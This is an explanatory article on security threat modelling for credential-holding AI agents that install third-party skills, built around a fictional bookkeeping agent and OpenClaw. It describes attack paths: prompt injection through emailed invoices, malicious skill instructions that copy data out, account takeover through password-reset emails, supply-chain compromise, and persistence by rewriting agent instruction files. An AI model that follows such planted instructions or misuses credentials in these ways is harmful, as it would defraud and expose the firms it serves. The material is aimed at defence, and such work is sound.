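# Security threat modelling for AI agents that install tools and hold credentials

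## Agents, skills, credentials and the parts of a threat model

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act on files, accounts and networks as well as produce text. Ordinary software called the harness passes text to the model, runs its tool calls and applies permission rules. Many agents hold credentials (passwords, keys, tokens and session cookies), which let whoever holds them act on some system. Since late 2025, many agents have also been able to extend themselves by installing skills, which are bundles of written instructions, often with scripts, that anyone may publish.

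Threat modelling means working out in advance what can go wrong with a particular system and what its owners will do about it. Software engineers have done this since about 1999. It suits agents that install other people's code while they have access to a bank account, but it is harder to do for them than for older software because a model chooses each step, and nobody can list in advance everything it might choose.

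### One request, followed through

An imaginary small firm uses a bookkeeping agent. Suppliers email the firm 400 invoices a month. The agent reads them, enters them in the accounting system and can pay them from a bank account holding $180,000. It may install a skill when it lacks a procedure, such as one for reading a supplier's unusual PDF layout. It runs on an office computer under the bookkeeper's user account and holds separate credentials for the mailbox, the accounting system and the bank.

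The bookkeeper asks the agent to enter this morning's invoice from the paper supplier. The harness assembles a text containing the firm's standing instructions, a description of every tool the agent may call, the names of the installed skills and the request. The model receives this text and generates more text, in this case a tool call that names a mail-search function and gives a sender and a date as arguments. Nothing has happened in the mailbox yet. The harness parses the call, checks it against its permission rules, attaches the mailbox credential and runs the function. When the email comes back, the harness appends it to the conversation as text and runs the model again. The model generates a second call, to create a bill for $640 in the accounting system. The cycle continues until the model generates an answer without a tool call, and the harness delivers that answer to the bookkeeper.

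Every tool call passes through the harness, so a rule enforced there, such as refusing any payment call above $1,000, applies whatever the model generates. The same limit written in the standing instructions works only when the model follows it. But if another tool runs shell commands, the model can propose a script that pays through the bank's website, and the harness rule would not block that payment because it covers only calls to the payment function.

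The other weak point is the returning email, which enters the same stream of text as the bookkeeper's request. Database software avoids the equivalent problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately so that a value can never become part of the command. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the skill format has no such separation. The email in this loop has none either, so a stranger can use prompt injection, putting sentences in an invoice that the model then follows as instructions.

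### OpenClaw and ClawHub

Much of the public evidence concerns OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 under the name Warelay. It runs on the user's own machine or server, calls an outside model such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and takes requests through messaging apps. It got its present name on 30 January 2026 and spread very fast around then. By 2 March its repository on the code-hosting site GitHub had 247,000 stars, which users give to projects as bookmarks. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure above 330,000. Stars measure attention rather than how many people run the software with real credentials.

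Wang and colleagues describe a gateway that authenticates callers and routes messages, a runtime that splits a task into steps and invokes tools, an interchangeable model, and a memory that persists across sessions. The gateway and runtime together make up the harness.

ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw's skills and plugins. Anyone whose GitHub account is at least a week old may publish there, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* page. Automated scanners check what people publish, and the registry by default hides a skill that more than three users have reported. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, says that ClawHub added two of its scanners after researchers reported malicious skills in February 2026. Installing from ClawHub takes one shell command, so an agent with shell access can do it as easily as its owner can.

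### Who wrote it, and as whom it runs

An operating system decides what a program may do largely by which user account started it. A program started by a bookkeeper can open the same files as the bookkeeper, and any program it starts normally can too. It therefore helps to know who wrote anything that gives an agent a new ability, and whose account it runs under.

A built-in tool comes from the harness's developers and runs with the harness's permissions. OpenClaw defines a tool as a typed function that the agent can invoke, and its built-in tools include functions to search the web, control a browser, send messages and run shell commands. The shell function matters most, because an agent that has it can do nearly everything its user account can do, even if it has few other tools.

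A skill may come from anyone, including the firm itself. In the format that the AI company Anthropic introduced in October 2025, it is a folder whose one required file, SKILL.md, opens with a name and a description and continues with instructions in ordinary prose. Other files and scripts may sit beside it. Li and colleagues describe how it loads:

- At startup the harness puts only the name and description of each skill into the model's text.
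- When the model judges a skill relevant to a request, the agent reads the full instructions.
- If those instructions refer to further files, the agent reads them as needed. If they call for a bundled script, the agent runs it, and only the script's output enters the model's text. The model never processes the source code.

The text of a skill has no permissions of its own but acts through the agent's existing tools, so a skill that is only a text file can still do anything the agent's shell can do. If a skill includes scripts, the harness determines where they run. The same skill runs in a sandbox (an environment that restricts which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach) on Anthropic's Claude API, but with the user's full local permissions under the coding agent Claude Code in its ordinary mode. Nobody can therefore judge whether a skill is safe without knowing which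 harness will run it. An author can list the tools a skill needs in its file, but the standard does not require harnesses to enforce the list. Claude Code applies it when authorising tool use, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores it.

OpenClaw also lets an agent write and save its own skills. These take effect immediately, and OpenClaw notifies the user, who can undo the change. OpenClaw's *Skills* page tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. The page also warns that restricting which skills an agent can see does not limit its use of the shell.

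OpenClaw's *Overview* describes plugins as packages that add capabilities to the running program: tools, model providers, message channels and skills. A plugin's author may be a third party, yet its code runs inside the harness's own process. GitLab's entry *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026) records that OpenClaw treats this code as trusted. A permission rule that the harness applies to the model's tool calls therefore gives no protection against a hostile plugin, because the plugin's code runs as part of the harness. ChatGPT's plugins of 2023 and 2024 were a different and much safer kind. They ran on their providers' servers, could perform only the operations in a declared list, and were reviewed before publication.

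A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to any agent that supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard released in November 2024. Before MCP, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate integrations. The publisher writes the server, and nobody has to review it before people install it. A local server usually runs under the user's account, like most programs on the machine. A remote server runs on its operator's computers and reaches the user's data through whatever credentials the user has given it. The model calls typed operations with defined parameters. Li and colleagues judge that this keeps part of the separation between instructions and data that is lost with skills.

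Finally, the agent can run scripts that it writes or downloads while it works. Their author is either the model or whoever controls the web address at the time of the download, and no registry keeps a copy to inspect afterwards. These scripts run through the shell function. In OpenClaw's default setup for a single trusted user, shell commands run on the host machine without an approval prompt, which OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes as intentional. OpenClaw also leaves its sandbox off by default. In the bookkeeper's office, the harness's developers, the author of a skill's script, a plugin author and the model can therefore all run code with the bookkeeper's permissions, which include reading the files that store credentials.

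### Credentials

Almost any credential works for whoever presents it. Kinds of credentials differ in how a thief steals them and what it takes to make a stolen copy useless.

| Credential | What it is | How thieves get it | How the owner revokes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | A secret that a person types to sign in | Fake login pages; leaks from other sites where the owner used the same one; notes and saved-password files | Change it, then end open sessions separately, because some services leave them running |
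| API key | A long random string that a program sends with each request | Configuration files, environment variables, published source code, logs, chat transcripts | Delete it at the issuing service and create another; many keys never expire by themselves |
| OAuth token | A string that a service issues to an application once the user consents, valid for named permissions (scopes) | The application's token store; a malicious application that persuades the user to consent | Withdraw the application's access; a short-lived access token already in circulation may work until it expires |
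| Session cookie | A string that a website leaves in the browser after sign-in, so that the user stays signed in | Malware, or any program that can read the browser's stored data; the thief usually skips both password and second factor | End the session at the website; deleting the local cookie leaves the thief's copy valid |
| Signing key | The private half of a key pair, which produces signatures that others check with the public half | Copying the key file; or, without copying it, getting a program that has access to the key to sign something | Remove the public half from every system that trusts it; earlier signatures may have had effects that nobody can reverse |

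The bookkeeping agent has an OAuth token for the mailbox, an API key for the accounting system and a session cookie for the bank's website, which it uses to make payments. Which components can read these credentials depends on where they are kept. OpenClaw injects the API keys that a user configures for skills into the host process. Plugins run in the same process, so they can read the keys without further permission.

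*Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, recommends that organisations give an agent dedicated credentials, supply them as short-lived tokens from a secure vault, and rotate them (replace them and cancel the old ones) regularly and after any odd behaviour. If an agent instead signs in with a bookkeeper's credentials, cancelling its access also locks out the bookkeeper, and the bank's log cannot show which of them made a payment. Short lifetimes help against a thief who copies a token and uses it later. They help much less against an attacker who steers the agent, because the agent keeps receiving new tokens and the attacker can act through it without stealing one.

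### The parts of a threat model

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. The most widely used outline is a set of four questions by Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft. Shostack (2024) defends their exact wording in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. The usual parts of a threat model fit under these questions.

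For security purposes, answering "What are we working on?" means describing the system's assets and trust boundaries. An asset is anything whose loss, exposure or corruption would hurt the owner. Here, the assets include the firm's $180,000, the mail, the accuracy of the books and the credentials. The agent's memory and configuration files are also assets, because anyone who alters them changes what the agent does later. A trust boundary is a point where data, code or instructions pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. This happens when an email arrives, a skill is added to the skills folder or a web page comes back as a tool result.

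Shostack observes that all threat modelling proceeds from some perspective, and where to draw the boundary depends on that perspective. OpenClaw's own threat model draws one boundary around each gateway, and everyone who can message an agent inside it shares that agent's authority over its tools. OpenClaw therefore counts prompt injection as a vulnerability only if the attack also gets past a permission policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. That rule is defensible for a software project sorting bug reports. For the bookkeeping firm, however, it means that a forged invoice could cause the agent to make a payment without any flaw in OpenClaw that its maintainers would recognise. The firm needs its own boundary, between the inbox and the language model.

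Answering "What can go wrong?" involves describing adversaries and attack paths. A useful description of an adversary states both abilities and limits. Li and colleagues, for example, assume an adversary who can publish skills under any identity, change a skill after people have installed it, and take over a legitimate author's account, but who cannot alter the model, break encryption or force anyone to install anything. An attack path is the sequence of steps that leads from the adversary's existing abilities to an asset being harmed. For example, someone emails an invoice with hidden instructions, the model follows them, the harness submits a payment, and the bank executes it. Blocking any one step stops that path but may not stop others.

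The word "threat" causes some confusion because security people use it for both a harmful action and the person behind it, as Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* notes. The first sense is better for agents, because an agent can pay the same invoice twice without any adversary being involved. Shostack's question, "What can go wrong?", covers that failure, while a list of adversaries would miss it. Checklists such as STRIDE, a mnemonic for six types of threat, help people search more systematically.

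Shostack gives four possible answers to the question "What are we going to do about it?": mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. The firm could take away the agent's access to the bank, which would eliminate fraudulent payments by the agent, or it could transfer part of the loss to an insurer. A control is a measure that blocks a path, limits the damage or reveals it. If the bank caps the agent's payments at $5,000 a day and someone checks the statement every second day, an attacker who controls the agent can take about $10,000 before anyone notices, instead of $180,000. That $10,000 is residual risk, the risk that remains after the chosen controls are in place, and the firm either accepts it or tightens the controls. According to a Singapore government case study quoted by CSA, people should accept such risks deliberately, and not because they overlooked a default setting.

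The last question is "Did we do a good job?" The Threat Modeling Manifesto changes this to a "good enough" job, which Shostack thinks helps beginners but is likely to draw attention away from the long term. For an agent, tests can provide part of the answer. CSA advises deliberately trying to make the controls fail before deployment, including checking that requests for human approval appear when they should. The answer also goes out of date faster than for most software, because each skill the bookkeeping agent installs changes the system that the firm analysed, and the agent can install one without telling anybody.

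## What a credential lets an agent do, and how to narrow it

The bookkeeper asked the agent to enter one invoice for $640. The task requires reading one email and creating one bill, but the agent's credentials also let it read the rest of the firm's mail, rewrite the books and empty the bank account. Engineers described this kind of excess authority in the 1970s and 1980s, and two of their ideas, least privilege and the confused deputy, apply to agents with little change.

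### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, every program should have only the privileges it needs to do its job. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) extended the principle to users and made it one of eight design principles for secure systems. The paper gives two main reasons for it (on a page reprinted in *Principles*, Levchenko's 2017 slides for a university security course). Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error, and it shortens investigations because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. Neither reason depends on an attacker, so the principle applies to an agent that pays an invoice twice as well as to one that a fraudster has manipulated.

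Least privilege is easiest to apply when a program's author knows what the program will do. A payroll program that writes one file needs permission to write that file. An agent's owner cannot confidently list the permissions it will need, because the model chooses the steps while it works. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions are not fully predictable at deployment.

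Much of the research on securing agents applies one policy to every user of a product. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 designs that let permissions differ from user to user. One of them, MiniScope, uses an integer linear program to find the smallest sufficient set of privileges. Five others predict a policy from context, such as the user's request, which saves effort, but the prediction can be wrong. Michael and Roesner looked for designs that ask little of the user, state the policy formally and enforce it deterministically (with ordinary code that gives the same answer every time), but none of the 21 fully achieved all three. For now, the bookkeeping firm has to narrow the agent's privileges by hand, and it will usually leave the agent with somewhat more than any single task requires.

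### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler there and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used in a file in the system directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to send the debugging output there. The customer probably could not have written to that file directly, but the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence, and the compiler destroyed the billing records.

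Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files and would acquire more. The code was correct when written and became wrong only when somebody added the licence. Hardy traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the customer who ran it. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for which file.

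Hardy's solution is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to a particular object. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a ticket for a file instead of a file name. The ticket identifies the file and authorises the write, so a customer with no right to the billing file has no ticket for it to give the compiler.

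An agent that runs with its user's full permissions is in the same position as the compiler, but outsiders can influence far more of what it does. Tymshare's customer controlled one file name, whereas someone who emails the bookkeeping agent may influence which tool runs, with what arguments and how often. This is possible because the email enters the same text from which the model generates every tool call. The sender has no authority over the firm's bank account, but the agent can spend everything in it. The agent is therefore a confused deputy once it starts reading outside mail, even if nobody has exploited it yet. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places confused deputy attacks at the stage where agents acquire tools. That fits Hardy's account, because a model that only produces text has no authority for an attacker to misuse.

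Capabilities solve only part of this problem. The firm can make the payment tool accept a reference to an approved supplier record instead of an account number, so that an email cannot introduce a new destination. Tymshare's programmers could decide in advance that the compiler should use the customer's ticket to write debugging output and its own ticket to write statistics. But in an agent, the model selects the ticket as it runs, after it has read the stranger's text, and it may select the wrong one. So the firm also has to limit which tickets the agent holds.

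### Effective authority

A list of permissions usually understates what an agent can do, because the agent can use one permission to gain another. Saltzer and Schroeder use "domain" for the set of objects that a user or program can currently access directly. An agent's effective authority is wider and covers everything it can bring about, directly or in several steps, with the credentials and tools it can reach.

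An owner can work out an agent's effective authority by listing what the agent can do now, adding whatever those actions would provide, such as new credentials, control of further accounts or changed settings, and repeating the exercise with the longer list until a round adds nothing. In symbols, if E₀ is the direct list and G(E) is everything that someone could gain by using E, then Eₙ₊₁ = Eₙ ∪ G(Eₙ), and the effective authority is the set at which this sequence stops growing. It includes everything that is possible, however unlikely the agent is to do it. The following cases show how far it can differ from the permission the owner had in mind.

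**Read access to email.** Suppose the firm gives the agent a token that can read the bookkeeper's mailbox but cannot send or delete anything. Anyone can open the payroll provider's website, enter the bookkeeper's address and click "forgot password". The provider then emails a link that lets whoever opens it set a new password. An agent that can read the mailbox and open web pages can do all of this alone. It can therefore take over any account that uses the mailbox for recovery, unless the account also requires something the agent cannot reach, such as a code from the bookkeeper's phone. A code sent by email adds no protection. The firm can prevent these takeovers by giving the agent a separate mailbox that receives only invoices and has no accounts registered to it.

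An API key's effective authority depends on which operations the service accepts with it, not on why the owner created it. Suppose the firm creates a key for the accounting system so that the agent can look up supplier names. Many services issue only one kind of key, and NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agents and identity, notes that API keys give broad access and cannot express finer limits. If this key also permits changes to supplier records, the agent can replace the paper supplier's bank details with somebody else's, without any access to the bank. The next payment then goes to the wrong account, even if a person makes it by hand and checks the amount.

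Suppose a firm keeps some money in cryptocurrency and its agent holds a key that can sign transfers. A bank can freeze an account, and it can sometimes recall a payment or refund a fraudulent one, but normally no institution can cancel a transfer once a blockchain network has confirmed it. If an attacker gets the key to an ordinary wallet, the owner usually can't revoke it and has to move the remaining money to a new wallet before the attacker takes it. The agent can therefore expose the firm to a larger loss than an agent that can pay the same amount from a bank account. Controls that detect a problem only after a transfer is confirmed can protect only the money still in the wallet.

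A credential can also let an agent do less than its permission list suggests. If the bank sends a confirmation to the bookkeeper's phone before it pays any new recipient, the agent cannot pay a stranger with the session cookie alone. This protection holds only while the agent cannot access the phone's messages, and many people sync their messages to their computers.

### Stealing a credential and misusing it in place

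An attacker can exploit the agent's bank access by copying the credential, for example with a malicious skill that reads the browser's stored cookies. The attacker can then use the copy from another computer, even while the agent is switched off. The harness's permission rules don't apply to that use, and its log shows nothing the attacker does after the copying.

Alternatively, the attacker can leave the credential where it is and get the agent to use it. This works only if the agent is running and the model follows the planted text, and every payment is subject to any rules the harness and the bank apply. But the attacker never needs to see the secret, so hiding it gives no protection against this attack.

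An attacker can misuse an agent's credential without copying it. In March 2025 AIXBT, an agent that posted market commentary and controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, sent out about 55 ether, then worth roughly $106,000. According to its maintainer, an intruder had gained access to the agent's control dashboard and queued messages that led it to make the transfer. If that is right, the intruder did not need a copy of the wallet's key, so storing the key more securely would not have prevented the loss, but a low limit on transfers would have prevented most of it.

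### Short-lived, narrow tokens

An OAuth token can specify which service should accept it, which operations it permits, and when it expires. If the agent's token for reading mail expires after fifteen minutes, a thief who finds it in a log file hours later can't use it, but a long-lived key in the same file would still work.

Short token lifetimes also limit how long a service can rely on an outdated access decision. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a system to check every access to every object, and they were sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A token stores such a result. If the owner dismisses the bookkeeper or discovers a fraud after the token is issued, a service that does not consult the issuer will keep accepting the token until it expires.

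Because most tokens work for whoever presents them, NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) against many kinds of token theft. Under DPoP, the application keeps a private key and signs a fresh proof for each request, so a copied token fails without the key. The protection is weaker if the thief can run code on the agent's computer, because that code may also be able to use the key. A refresh token, which an application exchanges for new access tokens, is often stored in the same place as the short-lived token, according to *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Help Net Security's interview with Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax. A thief who takes the refresh token has a long-lived secret.

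Unlike a short lifetime, a narrow scope also limits misuse of a credential that hasn't been stolen. Ordinary scopes are coarse ("read mail", "make payments"). An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets an application ask for a much more specific permission, such as one payment of $640 to the paper supplier for one invoice. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in Biometric Update, describes how to make such a permission single-use. The workflow records the agent, the person's account, the resource and a single permitted action. The receiving system compares the agent's submission with that record and accepts only one match. If the reply gets lost and the agent tries again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of acting again. Unused authority expires. In the bookkeeper's office, this would also prevent a duplicate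 payment when the agent mistakes a timeout for a failure and retries.

A manipulated agent holding such a permission can still submit the one action it covers. If a fraudster's invoice fooled the person who authorised the payment, the money will go to the fraudster even though the token is valid, specific and short-lived. Many banks and accounting services also don't offer permissions this precise, so the firm can only ask for the limits its software suppliers support.

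### A separate identity for the agent

The agent currently signs in to the bank as the bookkeeper. Thakker would rule this out, partly because the agent inherits all of the bookkeeper's access, and recommends that an agent always have its own identity. If an agent does a job for the business, such as sorting support tickets, it should act as itself, with permissions for that job. If it carries out a task for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both it and that person are allowed to do.

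That last rule limits the agent to the intersection of its own permissions and the bookkeeper's. If the bookkeeper may approve salaries but the agent may not, a request from the bookkeeper does not let the agent approve one. If the agent may read the director's invoices for some other purpose, a junior colleague who may not read them cannot obtain them by asking the agent. This prevents what Hardy's customer did, which was to use a deputy's authority to do something the customer could not do directly. However, the rule relies on the request coming from the person named in it. Instructions in an email that the agent reads while working for the bookkeeper would be attributed to the bookkeeper.

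OAuth Token Exchange can issue a token that identifies both the user and the agent. If a service doesn't support agent identities, the firm can often create an ordinary second user account with fewer rights for the agent. NIST acknowledges that consumers are in a worse position, because a shop or bank may be unable to tell an agent from the customer whose password it is using, and standards for agent credentials tied to a user's identity are at an early stage.

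Separate identities also let a system require two parties for one action. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this to a bank's safe-deposit box, which opens only with two keys. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Thakker would let an agent that manages a company's servers propose changes, which would then go through the same review as a person's. The bookkeeping agent could likewise prepare payments under its own identity, and the bank would hold them until the bookkeeper released them. If the agent can also operate the bookkeeper's browser, it can release the payments itself.

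### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a separate service that holds the secret and makes the authorised call, so that the agent never sees the secret. With a broker in place, a payment would go through these steps:

1. The agent sends the broker a request to pay the paper supplier $640. The request contains no bank credential.
2. The broker verifies which agent sent it and checks the request against its rules.
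3. The broker obtains a short-lived credential for that call, or takes a stored key from its vault if the bank offers nothing better.
4. The broker attaches the credential, sends the request to the bank and returns the bank's answer to the agent.

A malicious script that searches the agent's files, environment variables and conversation can no longer find a bank credential to steal. For services that accept only permanent API keys, Thakker considers a broker the only way to keep the key away from the agent.

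Hiding the secret in a broker does not prevent its misuse. If a forged invoice leads the model to request a payment to a fraudster, the broker attaches a genuine credential and the bank pays. Thakker describes a broker that serves every request as "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". The broker's rules at step 2 can stop the payment, but the firm has to write them separately, as caps, lists of permitted destinations and similar limits.

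If the broker is installed carelessly, it may not even protect the credential from theft. A vault on the same machine as the agent has only moved the secret, in Thakker's words, and in this office a script with the bookkeeper's permissions might read the vault's files. The broker should run on another machine, or at least under an account that the agent cannot use. It should also check where each request is going, since an agent could otherwise have it send the bank credential to an attacker's server. The bank's replies need attention too, because if the agent can call a function that creates a new API key, the reply will give the agent that key without the broker's protection.

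### Spending caps, payee lists and signed mandates

A spending cap enforced by the bank limits how much money an attacker can move, however they gained access. If the harness enforces it instead, the cap doesn't stop a thief with a copied cookie or a script that uses the bank's website. The cap must also be cumulative. With a cap of $1,000 per payment and no daily limit, an attacker can empty the $180,000 account in 180 payments, which software can submit in minutes.

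A cap blocks payments by amount alone, so a false invoice for $640 passes. A low cap also blocks legitimate payments. If the firm's 400 monthly invoices average $250, it pays out $100,000 a month, or an average of about $4,760 a day over 21 working days. A daily cap of $5,000 barely covers that, so a person would have to handle the excess whenever a large bill or a busy morning pushed the total over the cap.

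A payee list restricts where the money can go. Following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the firm should list permitted recipients, not forbidden ones. An honest supplier left off the list will soon complain about not being paid, but nobody may notice a payment to a fraudster missing from a list of forbidden recipients. The bank should hold the list, tied to account numbers instead of names, and the agent's credential should not be able to change it. If payments take their account numbers from supplier records that the agent can edit, the list protects very little. Even a sound list permits a duplicate or inflated payment to a genuine supplier. The firm has a fair chance of getting that money back, but a dishonest supplier can still profit.

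Signed mandates tie the limits to a particular purchase. Google announced the best-known scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. As first published, it requires a user who is present for the purchase to sign a "cart mandate" that fixes the goods and the price. If the agent is to buy something later, the user signs an "intent mandate" in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. A separate "payment mandate" is used to notify the bank and card network that an agent took part. Changing the signed details invalidates the signature, so a manipulated agent cannot turn approval for a $640 order of paper into a $6,400 order of something else. The signatures also provide evidence in any later dispute over what the user authorised.

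The protection depends on what the user signs and on who can sign. An intent mandate to buy office supplies for up to $5,000 is broad enough that an attacker could steer the agent to a fraudulent shop. If any program in the bookkeeper's account can use the signing key, the agent can approve its own purchases. Biometric Update's opinion piece therefore recommends that riskier requests require a confirmation the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login key that a phone or security device keeps) or a biometric check. A mandate also has no effect on a payment route that does not require one. The bookkeeping firm pays suppliers by bank transfer, so it would benefit only if its bank refused transfers without a valid mandate.

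### The most the firm can lose

These controls make it possible to put a figure on the blast radius. Let B be the money the agent can reach, C the daily cap, and D the number of days until somebody notices a fraud and stops the payments. The largest direct loss is then

L = min(B, C × D).

With B = $180,000, C = $5,000 and D = 2, this gives the $10,000 already mentioned. Without a cap, quick detection does not help, because a single payment can take everything. The other rows of the table follow from the same rule.

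| Arrangement | Time until payments stop | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2 days | $180,000 |
| $1,000 per payment, no daily limit | 2 days | $180,000 |
| $5,000 a day | 2 days | $10,000 |
| $5,000 a day | 30 days | $150,000 |
| $5,000 a day, from a separate account holding $8,000 | 30 days | $8,000 |

The cap protects the account only if someone notices the misuse in time, as the 30-day row shows. After 36 days without anyone looking, the capped agent could have emptied the account, just like the uncapped one. A small separate account limits the loss even if nobody notices, so it especially suits a signing key whose payments nobody can reverse. An automatic top-up from the main account removes that advantage.

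The $10,000 figure also depends on details that the firm should check with its bank. "A day" may mean any 24 hours or a calendar day. If the allowance resets at midnight, an attacker can spend $5,000 late on Monday, $5,000 on Tuesday and $5,000 on Wednesday, all within 48 hours, so the maximum is $15,000. Losses can grow until the payments stop, so if an employee spots the fraud on Wednesday but cannot reach the bank until Friday, the attacker has two more days to spend. A single cap must cover all the credentials the agent can reach, because two cards with separate $5,000 limits allow $10,000 a day in total. The agent must also have no way to raise the cap.

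The formula covers only money the agent pays out. An attacker who changes supplier bank details in the accounting system can also divert payments that people make themselves, up to those people's spending limits. A payment cap doesn't limit the losses from leaked mail or corrupted accounting records either.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has begun to turn these controls into guidance for organisations but has not yet published its planned practical guide. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercially available products, is responsible for the work. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026, proposed a project on identifying and authorising agents, linking them to the people they act for, logging their actions and tracking the data they use. It focused on agents inside organisations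 and left external agents from untrusted sources for later. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the programme entry for a conference session, reports more than 600 formal responses.

The August post criticised four habits that make agents easy to deploy: sharing a person's credentials, issuing long-lived keys, granting broad access and running agents under local user accounts. The bookkeeping firm does all four. On 15 September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. That month the NCCoE outlined a demonstration of agent identity and authorisation in software development and operations, according to the FedScoop commentary *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*.

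NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. What an agent may do should be separate from what it decides to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST calls for combining delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions, and does not claim that any one principle stops a confused deputy attack. It concedes that current standards and products do not fully meet every principle.

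The project's name now uses "SI" instead of the concept paper's "AI" because a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence". By mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page had a summary of the public comments and an online resource hub, and the centre was still accepting comments on a rolling basis. A later practice guide is due to include the example implementations, with build details that a firm could copy.

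## Installed skills: code and instructions from strangers

Limits on credentials reduce what an attacker can do after gaining control of an agent. A malicious skill can provide that control without a break-in, because the owner or the agent installs it. Suppose the bookkeeping agent cannot read the paper supplier's new PDF invoices and finds a skill for them on a public registry. The folder it downloads might contain:

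- a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a one-sentence description ("extracts line items and totals from supplier invoices");
- instructions in the rest of that file, which tell the agent to run a script on the invoice, compare the total with the sum of the lines, and download the PDF first if the email contains only a link;
- the script itself, which needs a PDF library and names it without fixing a version;
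- a second document on particular suppliers' layouts.

An ordinary software package also contains strangers' code, and a Python package can normally read the same files as the person who runs it. The security company Snyk (2026) therefore overstates the difference when it contrasts skills with traditional packages that run in isolation. The more important difference is that an agent acts on a skill's written instructions, whereas a computer does nothing with a package's README file. If SKILL.md contains an instruction to copy each invoice to an outside address, the agent may do so even if none of the code in the folder is malicious.

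Li and colleagues point out that the model receives a skill's opening lines at startup, so instructions placed there can influence the agent even if it never uses the skill. A reviewer who skims this description and studies only the body can therefore miss instructions that have a wider reach than those in the body.

Malicious instructions do not always work. The Skill-Inject benchmark tested 202 pairs of a harmful instruction and a task across 23 skills. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacks succeeded in 7–17% of cases on Claude Opus 4.5 and in 57–83% on Google's Gemini models. Newer models may resist more attacks, but an agent may use the same skill every day. If each use were an independent trial at 7%, ten uses would give the attack about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

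### From author to agent

Li and colleagues divide a skill's life into four phases: creation, distribution, deployment and execution. They sort 19 attack scenarios into seven categories according to what the attacker does.

When a skill is created, its author controls both the instructions and the code, and nothing checks that either matches the skill's description. An honest author can also create an opening for an attacker, for instance by naming a package that does not exist.

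To distribute a malicious skill, an attacker needs a person or an agent to choose it. People tend to choose by name and popularity, so attackers register names that resemble popular ones and inflate download counts and ratings. Agents choose by description, which the attacker also writes. An attacker who takes over an honest author's account doesn't need to persuade anyone, because existing users receive the malicious version as a routine update. Li and colleagues call this category supply chain compromise.

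Deployment is when a user installs the skill and the harness begins to trust it. Consent abuse covers attacks that exploit the breadth of that trust.

During execution, a skill can cause harm through prompt injection, malicious code or data theft. The injected text may come from the skill itself or from a web page that a legitimate skill fetches. Some effects last beyond the session. Many agents read standing instructions from files such as AGENTS.md at startup, so a skill that can write to those files can change what the agent does even after someone deletes the skill. Li and colleagues recommend monitoring such files for unauthorised changes and making configuration files read-only unless the user confirms a change. In the last category, a compromised agent passes malicious instructions to other agents, though Li and colleagues found no documented case involving skills.

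The phases form a loop because each new version goes through distribution again, while existing users' approval of an older version still stands. Removing a skill from a registry does not delete the copies on users' machines, since the format has no way to recall them.

### The consent gap

Often, the user is asked about a skill only at installation. The user means to approve the actions declared in the skill's description and optional fields, but the skill can direct the agent to take any available action. The consent gap is the set of actions available to the agent that the skill doesn't declare. The invoice skill declares that it reads a PDF and returns its text. Its consent gap includes searching the mailbox, changing supplier records and paying from the bank account.

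The approval applies to all later sessions and covers deleting files as well as reading them. It is tied to the skill's identity instead of its content, so if the skill's author changes the instructions, the new version inherits the approval. The standard does not require the harness to tell the user about the change.

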